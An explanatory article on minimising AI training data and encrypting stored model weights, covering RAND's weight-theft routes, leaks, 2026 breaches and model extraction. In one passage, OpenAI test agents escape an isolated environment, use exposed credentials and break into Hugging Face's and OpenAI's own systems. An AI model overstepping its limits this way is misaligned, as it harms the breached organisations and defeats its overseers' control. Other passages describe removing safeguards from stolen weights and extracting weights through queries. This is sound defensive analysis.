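# Minimising AI training data and encrypting stored model weights as security controls

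## What are training sets and model weights, and what do the two controls do?

Training-data minimisation and the encryption of stored model weights are two security measures for machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The examples make up the training set. Training turns them into a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, which are enough to run the model when combined with a comparatively small amount of code. Minimising data means collecting, using and keeping only what a stated purpose needs. Encrypting weights means storing them in scrambled form, so that a copied file is useless without the key. Both ideas come from outside AI. Here they are used to guard against theft of the data, either directly or through the model, and theft of the model itself.

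### From raw data to an answered question

A developer might train a language model with one trillion parameters on text from the web, then fine-tune it to handle a company's enquiries. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, more specific set, in this case transcripts of the company's customer-service calls.

Training data starts as a raw corpus of crawled web pages and transcripts exported from the company's call system, with the duplicates, spam, names and phone numbers still in them. Engineers then produce a cleaned corpus by running programs that remove repeated and worthless text and turn the rest into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. They usually keep the raw corpus too, because someone may want to filter it differently later. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, warns that machine learning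 training data is hard to track because it is spread across many formats and places, some of them in the hands of other companies. In its guidance, the ICO asks technical teams to record every movement of personal data and to delete files they no longer need, such as compressed archives made to move a dataset between two systems.

Training starts with random weights. The software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole corpus, on thousands of processors, for weeks or months. Because processors fail, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is one or more files containing the current weights. A checkpoint meant for resuming the run also contains other data the training program needs, commonly two more numbers for every weight, and can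 be several times the size of the weights alone. A long run leaves many checkpoints, and fine-tuning on the transcripts adds more.

The finished checkpoint goes into storage, with backups somewhere else, and every backup is another copy to guard. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, recommends protected and regularly tested backups of validated models and clean training sets, so that an organisation can recover after an attack.

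To run the model, a server reads the file from storage over the data centre's network and loads the weights into its processors' memory. A trillion-parameter model is usually too big for one chip, so the server splits it across several. A busy service runs many such groups of chips in parallel, and each group, called a deployed replica, holds a complete copy of the weights. When a customer's question arrives, a replica converts it to tokens and passes them through a long series of multiplications by the weights to produce the answer one token at a time, without changing the weights.

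The model doesn't use the training set in that last step, so the developer could erase every transcript and the model would answer exactly as before. (Some older kinds of model are exceptions. The ICO points to support vector machines and k-nearest-neighbours models, which contain some of their training examples in raw form by design.) So the data and the weights need separate protection. Each exists in several copies, and a thief needs only one of them.

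### How big is a weight file?

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which is two bytes. For the example model the sum is

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes.

A portable drive from an ordinary electronics shop holds that much.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a real model of this size that can serve as a check. Mistral published its one trillion parameters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes tools for running models locally, gives the model's size as 1.1 terabytes in an 8-bit format. That is about one byte per parameter, so a 16-bit format would take roughly twice as much space.

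Storing most weights in far fewer bits can make the file much smaller. Unsloth offers a 378-gigabyte version that keeps 95% of the original's top-1 accuracy (how often the model's first choice is right) and a 223-gigabyte version that keeps 91%. The smallest version fits in 256 gigabytes of memory, which some desktop computers have. A thief who could first compress the example model this way would have about a ninth as much data to move and would not need a data centre to run the model.

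The thief also avoids nearly all the expense of producing the weights. The developer paid to gather and clean the training data, for processors and electricity, and for the experiments and failed runs that preceded the successful one. Copying the weights takes a drive and some time. Further training can improve a model without making it harder to copy, because it normally changes the values of the weights but not their number. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between its public preview and the release of its weights, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work at a command line, rose from 28% to 41%.

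### What data minimisation means

British data protection law requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. For AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) guidance on this rule essentially means using data about fewer people, including fewer facts about each person, and storing the data for less time.

For the example model, fewer records would mean fine-tuning on a sample of the calls, if that gives good enough answers. Fewer fields would mean cutting account numbers and phone numbers out of the transcripts, since the model can learn to explain a refund policy without them. In the ICO's example, a bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan should process only the financial and demographic details that help with the prediction. The ICO also says that if a model is designed to use the last 12 months of data, the organisation's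 retention policy should be to delete anything older. Once a model is settled and nobody expects to retrain it, the training data may have no further use.

The ICO says an organisation may not collect personal data on the off-chance that it will prove useful, and that a later improvement in predictions does not justify the collection. It accepts that more data generally makes a model more accurate, but its test is whether the organisation could reach *sufficient* accuracy with less.

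The legal rule on data minimisation covers only personal data. As a security control, minimisation also covers other sensitive data, such as passwords left in source code or a client's unpublished accounts.

Deleting a phone number from the corpus after training does not undo its influence on the weights, so engineers have to remove it before training to keep it out of both. Shorter retention therefore mainly protects the dataset, while cutting records and fields before training also protects the model.

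### What encryption means, and when it applies

Encryption scrambles a file using a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. (Some systems use different keys for scrambling and unscrambling.) A common key length is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which allows about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try. The encrypted weight file still takes up 2 terabytes, but only the 32-byte key has to stay secret, even if someone copies the file.

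Whether the scrambling helps depends on what the file is doing at the time. Security practice distinguishes three states of data, and Megas and colleagues set out their advice on data security under the same three:

- **At rest.** The example model's checkpoints and backups sit on disks. With encryption, someone who walks off with a disk, or copies the raw contents of the storage system, has noise.
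- **In transit.** The file is crossing a network, from storage to a server or from one data centre to another. A separate layer of encryption covers the journey, with its own short-lived keys.
- **In use.** The weights are in memory and the processors are multiplying by them. Ordinary processors can work only on plain numbers, so the server has to decrypt the file first.

Encryption at rest protects model weights only while they are in storage. An intruder who can read a running server's memory can read the weights unencrypted. So can an intruder who has taken over an account with permission to open the weights file, because the storage system decrypts the file for anyone using that account.

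The training set passes through the same three states, as transcripts are stored, sent to the training cluster, and held in memory during the run. For data at rest, Megas and colleagues say that the stakes are high for AI but the remedies are the same encryption and backups that any other software needs. They are more concerned about data in use, and compare two services that look things up in a database. The owner of a service that sends fixed queries can tightly control which records come out, while the owner of one that uses AI to search by meaning has much less control over what the user sees.

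### How the two controls fit together

In the same draft, Megas and colleagues link the two by writing that, as a general rule, a model is as sensitive as its training data and whatever data it can reach while answering. The wording may still change. In mid-November 2026, the project page for NIST's profile, now called the *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for super intelligence), still listed its status as reviewing comments.

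The sentence is based on memorisation, which means that training can leave particular examples recoverable from the weights. It works better as a rule for handling files than as a measurement of what they contain, because a model does not contain its whole training set. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes of text per token, would come to 60 terabytes, and 2 terabytes of weights cannot hold all of that word for word. The weights can easily hold a few thousand phone numbers, though, and because the developer seldom knows in advance which ones, it is cautious to treat the weight file as carefully as the transcripts.

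If the weights may reveal the training data, the expected harm to the people in the transcripts is roughly the chance that a thief gets a usable file multiplied by the amount that file reveals. Encryption lowers the chance, and minimisation lowers the amount revealed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 10% a year and the file would expose 1,000 people, so the expected number exposed is 100 a year. Encryption that cuts the chance to 2% would reduce that number to 20, as would cleaning the transcripts so that the weights could expose only 200 people. Doing both would reduce it to 4. Nobody knows the true figures for a real model precisely, but because the two quantities multiply, having one control is a poor reason to skip the other.

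The two controls also have different limits. Minimisation does almost nothing to protect the model as a product, because a stolen model with no phone numbers in it answers questions just as well for the thief. The ICO separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model itself and can inspect its parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send queries and study the replies. Encrypting the stored weights hinders only white-box attacks, while keeping sensitive records out of the training set helps against both kinds. If a developer publishes its weights, as Mistral did, encryption no longer protects them, and any private information left in them is exposed to anyone who downloads them.

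The two controls only partly cover the second half of the NIST sentence, about data the model can access. If the customer-service system looks up a caller's order history and adds it to the model's input, that history was never in the training set or the weight file. Protecting it requires restricting what the system may fetch and for whom.

### Secrecy is not integrity

Everything so far concerns confidentiality, meaning who can read the data and the weights. Integrity is a separate property, meaning that the data and weights are still what their owner believes them to be. An attacker may want to change a model without reading it. One way is data poisoning, which means planting training examples that teach the model something harmful, such as transcripts in which the agent sends customers to a fraudulent refund line. Another is to replace the finished checkpoint with a doctored one.

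Plain encryption stops neither the poisoned transcripts nor the swapped model. If the transcripts are in the corpus before the developer encrypts it, they will still be there after decryption. A swapped model gets through if the loading software accepts unencrypted files or the attacker can encrypt the replacement. With some common encryption methods, an attacker without the key can also flip chosen bits of the encrypted file and so flip the same bits of the decrypted weights. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag that only a key holder can compute, so the loader can detect any alteration to the encrypted file. It does not stop someone from restoring an older, genuine checkpoint unless the loader also checks that the version is the expected one.

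Catalogues of threats and controls treat confidentiality and integrity separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks, lists data poisoning and privacy breach as separate keywords. Google's *Controls*, a list of security measures matched to the risks they address, has one entry for restricting access to models and data, in storage and in production, and another for making their integrity verifiable. Both entries cover poisoning and tampering, but only the access entry covers model theft.

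Minimisation modestly improves integrity, because a smaller corpus from fewer sources is easier to inspect. Developers can also remove sensitive and poisoned data in one step, which Google lists as a single control called training data sanitisation. For example, a developer scanning the transcripts for phone numbers can scan for planted refund lines at the same time.

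## How can a model be stolen, and who could do it?

A thief could get the customer-service model through staff, suppliers, backups or the running service, as well as by breaking into the system that stores it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) lists 38 such routes, which it calls attack vectors. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), and searched for real attacks of each kind. They included a vector if they found an example, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public. According to RAND, attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38, though many of its examples concern ordinary targets, such as the password manager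 LastPass.

### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

| RAND's category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses flaws in software, known or newly found, to make a machine obey |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricks staff, guesses passwords or uses exposed ones |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploits flaws or deliberate backdoors in the system that checks who may enter |
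| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finds a wrong setting, a less guarded copy or a weaker way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or copies the model through its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, reads signals that equipment gives off, or reaches a network cut off from the internet |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Plants a device, enters the building or, at the extreme, sends soldiers |
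| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Goes through a supplier's equipment, code or access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or extorts staff, or gets an accomplice hired |

An attacker needs only one of these routes to work, and RAND stresses that strength against one category does not make up for a gap in another. If each of the nine categories gave a determined attacker an independent 2% chance of success in a year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Closing one category completely would lower that only to about 15%. RAND gives the example of a well-defended organisation that has another, less secure copy of the weights somewhere. A long training run leaves many checkpoints that could become that copy.

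The experts also scored how feasible each vector was for different attackers, on a scale from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with basic security. RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so a score of 5 does not mean that the attacker would probably steal them. Opinions varied relatively little on ordinary hacking but a lot on suppliers, physical break-ins and recruited staff. On AI-specific attacks, the experts agreed mainly that they were uncertain.

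RAND thinks its list may understate the danger. Many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Who the attackers are, and the five security levels

Attackers differ in money, skill, staff and existing access. RAND combines these differences into one scale of five classes, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. For each class, RAND defines a security level, which is the protection a system needs to stop attackers of that class.

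| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protection for weights that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Access controls and logs; encryption of the weights on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only; a watch on copies; keys in a key management system, which controls who may use them |
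| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tightly controlled access, through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; confidential computing, which protects weights in memory |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

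Encryption of stored weights appears at the lowest level of RAND's scale, and SL2 adds protection for the keys. Many of the measures that RAND adds from SL3 upwards deal with people and programs that can already open the file. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could therefore encrypt its weights well and reach SL2 but still be exposed to theft by a disgruntled engineer.

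The levels are cumulative, and the number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it expected some of the measures to require years of work and probably government help.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be reduced to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. So the upper levels are better read as informed judgement than as tested findings, and RAND itself says the benchmarks are neither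 a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### What encryption does against four of the routes

An attacker with stolen credentials can open whatever the account's owner can, so encryption at rest does not help if the account is allowed to load the weights. If the account can read the storage but not use the key, the attacker gets 2 terabytes of unreadable data. How well encryption protects against credential theft therefore depends largely on keeping those two permissions separate. Multifactor login also helps, because a stolen password is then not enough to log in.

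An insider already has access, and may know where the spare copies are and what normal activity looks like. Encryption would stop a technician who handles the disks but has no key, but not a researcher whose job involves opening the weights. RAND proposes reducing the number of people who can open the weights and changing the kind of access they have. Most work on a model does not require reading the whole file freely, so a researcher can have a program fine-tune the model on new data and return test scores without holding the weights. This also limits what an outsider can do after taking over the researcher's laptop.

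Whether a thief can get usable weights by compromising a supplier depends on what the supplier does. If a backup company stores the encrypted file and the developer keeps the key, the thief gets nothing useful. A cloud company that runs the model has the decrypted weights in its machines' memory, where the thief could read them unless special hardware protects them. The thief might also tamper with a software library that the developer loads into its training program. Encrypting the stored file would not prevent this theft, because the library can read the weights whenever the program can.

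Encryption at rest works best against attackers with physical access, as long as the key is not on the same hardware as the stolen or discarded drives. A server that is switched on is harder to protect, because both the weights and the key may be in its memory. Attackers can also use physical access to gain digital access. RAND illustrates how cheap this has become with a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device, which puts the attacker in roughly the same position as someone with stolen credentials.

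### What a thief can do with the weights

The most obvious use of stolen weights is to run the model without paying to train it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cites an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many employees need, and because a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weight file.

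A thief can also run stolen weights without the filters, monitoring and standing instructions that a developer puts around a hosted model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much these safeguards can matter. During a hacking test, a model's tendency to attack computer systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with the software and instructions that normally surround ChatGPT. Developers also build safeguards into the weights themselves by training models to refuse certain requests, but a thief can remove much of that training with further fine-tuning.

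A thief who runs a stolen model on their own machines can use it without a provider blocking the work or seeing the data. Running a model independently also has legitimate uses. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its analysts from submitting the attackers' commands for analysis. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysts switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on their own machines, where no outside provider could block the work or see the data.

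A hosted service can log questions, limit how many a customer sends and close suspicious accounts. A thief who runs the model on private hardware avoids these controls and can try millions of inputs without anyone noticing. The thief can also use the weights to calculate how each small change to an input alters the output. This makes it much quicker to find a prompt that defeats the safeguards, and the prompt will probably also work on the developer's live service while it runs the same weights. The thief can search in the same way for memorised training data, such as phone numbers from the call transcripts.

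A thief needs expensive hardware to run a stolen trillion-parameter model unless they compress it, and the copy does not get the developer's later improvements. But the developer cannot cancel the copy as it could a stolen password.

### Leaks by people who had permission

The best-known losses of weights happened without a break-in at the developer. In February 2023 Meta began giving LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, anyone could download a copy through a link on the message board 4chan, as Vincent (2023) reported in *Meta's Powerful AI Language Model Has Leaked Online*. The most likely source was an approved recipient.

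In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong model called miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it (Franzen, 2024, *Mistral CEO Confirms 'Leak' of New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance*). The file was a compressed version of an older model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copy. RAND cites this leak and one other when it counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

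LLaMA illustrates how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who receive the weights. If a developer sends them to 1,000 people and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping them private, the chance that somebody leaks them is still about 63%. Mistral had chosen only a few customers, but a contract with a company does not guarantee that every employee with access to the file will protect it. The watermark could help Mistral recognise its model after a leak, but not recover it.

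Encryption at rest would not have prevented either leak, because authorised recipients need a usable copy of the weights. A developer that wants outsiders to use a model without being able to pass it on has to either keep the weights and provide only the model's outputs, or deliver the weights to protected hardware that never releases them in readable form.

### Break-ins since December 2025

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, evidently not counting the two leaks. The closest thing to a confirmed case since then is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers.

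On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, which had given access to a number of customer accounts. The company first said that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it corrected this, saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). (Secrets are passwords and similar codes that let people or programs into a system.) *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the models more specifically as incomplete model weights.

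The second breach began on 23 October, when attackers got into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used that access to reach the machines and run their own program on them (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A person familiar with the matter told reporters that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

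Whether this was weight theft depends on details that are not public. An "incomplete" model could be a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which would work but less well, or only some of the files that make up a model, which might not work at all. The intruders may also have had access to the weights without copying them out. Criminals do seem to have reached some customers' weights, which is more than anyone had publicly confirmed a year earlier. Fireworks linked the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group, which RAND would place in OC3. If the models were customers' fine-tuned versions of published ones, the main loss would be whatever the fine-tuning had added, including any private records it left in the weights.

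The case also bears on data minimisation. Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, heard about the incident on 2 November, disconnected its systems and deleted all its data at Fireworks, but this was nine days after the second break-in. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data. Any data that Notion no longer needed but still stored there in October was at risk for no benefit.

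The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 went deeper, but no public evidence shows that weights were stolen. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models were working as agents, using software tools and taking long series of steps without a person directing them. They escaped, found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of the company's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one machine, collected production credentials, copied private files and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's account of the intrusion does not list model weights among the things taken, perhaps mainly because the agents were looking for solutions to the test problems.

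Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. The weights of those models were already published, so theft was a concern only for the private models that customers keep there. When Hugging Face published its first statement on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intruders had reached any customer data. Fireworks' correction is a reason to treat such early findings as provisional.

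Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family mainly responsible, but it found another checkpoint from the family on 29 July, so even the model's owner had trouble quickly accounting for every copy. OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed available copies from their old locations and began rekeying them, which means encrypting them under new keys. If an old key has leaked, rekeying protects the copies that a developer still controls, but not a copy that someone has already decrypted and taken.

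### How AI changes who can attack

RAND's single scale works best if skill, staff and money go together, so that only a large organisation can mount a long and inventive attack. AI agents weaken that link. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives evidence of this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). The institute hardened the range, a simulated company network for practising attacks, and did not deliberately plant a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, doing original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, less than the price of RAND's USB cable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

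The conditions made the task easier than a real theft. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, which ordinary customers face, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company may notice an attack and respond.

The Hugging Face break-in fills part of that gap, because the target was a working company with its own monitoring. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level control across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face detected them only after they had spent a weekend inside. Again the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one that did most of the work was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems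 during testing.

The evidence is therefore about what strong models can do with their safeguards off, so it matters who can get hold of such models. One way to get hold of one is to steal its weights, and a person who steals a model that is good at hacking can then use it as a tool for stealing the next one.

AI probably changes some of RAND's nine attack categories much more than others. It helps most with finding software flaws, using exposed credentials and noticing wrong settings or forgotten copies, all of which an agent can do remotely. It helps much less with getting into a guarded building. RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. Finding previously unknown flaws seems to have become more feasible, since OpenAI's agents found and used several in July. A developer that left some digital attacks out of its plans because only states could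 carry them out should probably reconsider them.

Size still gives large models some protection. One private file that the agents took through Hugging Face was 731 megabytes. The example model's 2-terabyte checkpoint is about 2,700 times larger, so it would be harder to send out of a company unnoticed. Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face's analysts used it to review more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack in hours, which they said would usually take days.

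### Copying a model without its file

Some criminals want access to a model and have no interest in its weights. They steal a company's login codes for a commercial AI service and resell the access, while the company is billed for the use. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Greig reported that Google's researchers saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and cumulative charges of up to $1 million at some organisations. Fireworks said its own breaches were part of this wider string of attacks.

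Others try to reconstruct a model from its answers, and RAND lists two ways to do it among the AI-specific vectors. Model extraction aims to recover the actual weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for one layer of commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They relied on the last step of a language model's calculation, which can be written as

z = W × s

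where s is a list of h numbers that the model has computed from the text so far, W is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z is the resulting list of scores, one per token. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand. Each list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h columns of W, whatever the question was. An attacker who collects more than h lists and counts how many of them are truly independent gets h, a figure that the company may have kept secret. With some further algebra, the same lists give W itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

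Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries, and found that h was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The method can't recover the deeper layers, because they are not a single multiplication. If the example model had a vocabulary of 100,000 and an h of 10,000, the last layer would contain one billion of its trillion parameters, or 0.1%. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers alerted them, but it showed that a service can leak exact weights through normal-looking queries.

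Distillation is the bigger worry in practice. The copier sends a model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to respond in the same way. The new model has different weights and may be much smaller, but it can gain a good part of the original's ability. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but doing it with a competitor's model is disputed.

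On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, so the accusation is partly about breaking terms of service. How much Chinese developers gained from distillation is also disputed. One unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the developers called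 it one factor among several.

A competitor can also try to steal the know-how for training a good model instead of copying a finished one. In a later report, RAND extended its framework to this know-how, which it calls "algorithmic insights", and listed 44 attack vectors against it. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are not all in one place.

Neither data minimisation nor encryption of stored weights prevents extraction or distillation, because someone copying a model this way needs only its answers. Minimisation can keep private records out of the copy, but the copy still acquires the model's abilities.

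The measures that do address copying apply to the service itself. To counter extraction, a provider can return only text, without detailed scores. RAND also recommends limiting how many answers one set of credentials can obtain (from SL3), altering outputs before sending them (SL4), and making every answer take the same time, so that timing reveals no information (SL5). To counter distillation, providers can check who their customers are, look for accounts that send unusually broad and systematic questions, and withhold the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training material. These steps make copying slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop a determined copier, who can spread the questions over many accounts. Limits that are too tight will also turn away honest customers with large workloads.

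## Why do security bodies give these two controls priority?

Guides to securing AI often recommend both controls but seldom rank them against other measures. The main exception is NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which gives its top rating to protecting stored data in general but does not single out encrypting weights. When researchers asked experts to score the most important work in AI security, neither control reached the top ten. The main reason to adopt them early is therefore that both are mature and fairly cheap, and can still limit the damage after another defence has failed.

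### What the guides rank

Megas and colleagues rate the security outcomes in NIST's draft from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). For an organisation that wants to secure an AI system, they rate protecting data at rest and data in use 1, backups 2 and data in transit 3. "Foundational" suggests groundwork that an organisation should already have, so a measure rated 3 is still needed. It is hard to tell from the draft why data at rest and data in transit are rated so differently. Megas and colleagues name the same dangers for both and say that standard cybersecurity practices apply to both. Perhaps they thought that most organisations already encrypt their network traffic.

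Access permissions, staff awareness, configuration settings and logs also get a 1, so the rating is less exclusive than it sounds. Megas and colleagues' reasons for protecting stored data are mostly about damage to the data: a model can't train on corrupted data, and it trains badly on data that someone has tampered with. They also mention leaks, but backups and integrity checks do more than encryption to protect against corruption and tampering. Their data-security advice to minimise sensitive data concerns what staff put into prompts when they use AI for cyber defence, not training sets.

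These ratings are provisional, like the rest of the draft. NIST planned to publish a fuller version in 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, gives minimisation a more prominent place in its guidance. In *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3*, Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) make "data minimization and obfuscation" one of their eight categories of control. They separate it from conventional security for two reasons. First, they assume that no model should be trusted to keep data confidential, so it is especially important to limit what the model receives. Second, they point out that AI works with statistical patterns, so developers can disguise data in ways that ordinary software does not allow. For example, a payroll program needs each person's exact salary, but a model that predicts staff turnover may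 work nearly as well with slightly altered salaries.

The same guidelines cover encrypted model files under conventional security. Abugharbia and colleagues first ask for strict access controls, mainly so that nobody can replace or modify a deployed model, and then list encryption at rest as one of several additional layers.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, gives the simplest reason for minimisation in *General controls*, part of its online guide to AI security: "we cannot leak what isn't there in the first place". It adds that AI models often cope with missing fields or incomplete records better than traditional applications do, so developers can remove more data before anything stops working. OWASP mentions encryption briefly, as one protection that may be available when an organisation deploys a model. It also warns that encrypting a database hardly helps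 if any user can read the data through its application.

Neither OWASP nor SANS ranks its categories. Their agreement should not be treated as independent support, because Abugharbia and colleagues designed the SANS list to match OWASP's guide, and one of their contributors works on OWASP's AI project.

RAND gives encryption more attention. Its *Baseline Security Controls* lists 36 controls for the design phase of an AI system, again without ranking them. One is to encrypt stored data and control access to it, and another gives model theft as a further reason to do so. But under the heading "Data collection and minimization", RAND asks only for checks that the organisation collects valid and authorised data, and the reason it gives is the risk of poisoning. An organisation could pass these checks while holding far more data than it needs.

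*AI Data Security* (2025) is a joint information sheet by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It lists ten practices, with encryption sixth, secure storage seventh, privacy techniques such as masking eighth and secure deletion ninth. The order roughly follows the life of a dataset, from finding a reliable source to wiping the old drives, so encryption's sixth place is little guide to its importance. Minimisation appears in a table of things to consider while collecting and processing data, not among the ten practices. The agencies examine three risks in detail, none of which is theft: unreliable data suppliers, poisoned data and drift (new data gradually ceasing to resemble what the model learned from).

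It seems fair to conclude from the guides that both controls belong in any AI security programme. The guides are much less helpful for deciding which control to choose if an organisation can afford only one this year, or whether either should come before stronger logins.

### What experts ranked instead

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked 14 people from industry, government and civil society to score possible projects for their importance to AI security. Neither minimising training data nor encrypting stored weights was in the top ten of 68 projects. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI scored highest. Confidential computing, which protects weights in use, came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came ninth (eighth in the published summary, which merges two projects on sharing information).

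The scoring method favoured projects that some participants considered vital. Participants scored each project from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If all ten members of a panel gave a project a 4, it would average 10. If three of them gave it a 5 instead, the average would rise to 37. The tenth-placed project averaged 35.2, so a measure that everyone considered important but nobody considered vital could not make the list. Confidential computing did well partly because participants agreed about it unusually closely.

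The wording of the projects also favoured unsolved problems. Most began with a call to develop, create or research something, and an instruction to encrypt files would have looked odd among them. Gekker and colleagues themselves call encryption in storage a traditional approach and argue that it leaves a gap in protection while the weights are in use.

Their list of the ten most cost-effective projects doesn't include either control, and the formula behind it goes some way to explaining why. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts in each area:

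cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Suppose two projects both score 40 for importance and 10 for effort. If nobody is working on the first, its overall score is 40 ÷ (10 × 1) = 4. If nine groups are working on the second, its overall score is 40 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.4. This is a sensible way for a funder to decide where one more project would add the most, but a poor guide to what a company should install, because a security product usually becomes easier to buy and use as more people work on it. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance but scored 0.02 overall, the lowest of the 20 projects with published scores. Storage encryption is far more widespread, so it would probably have scored badly too.

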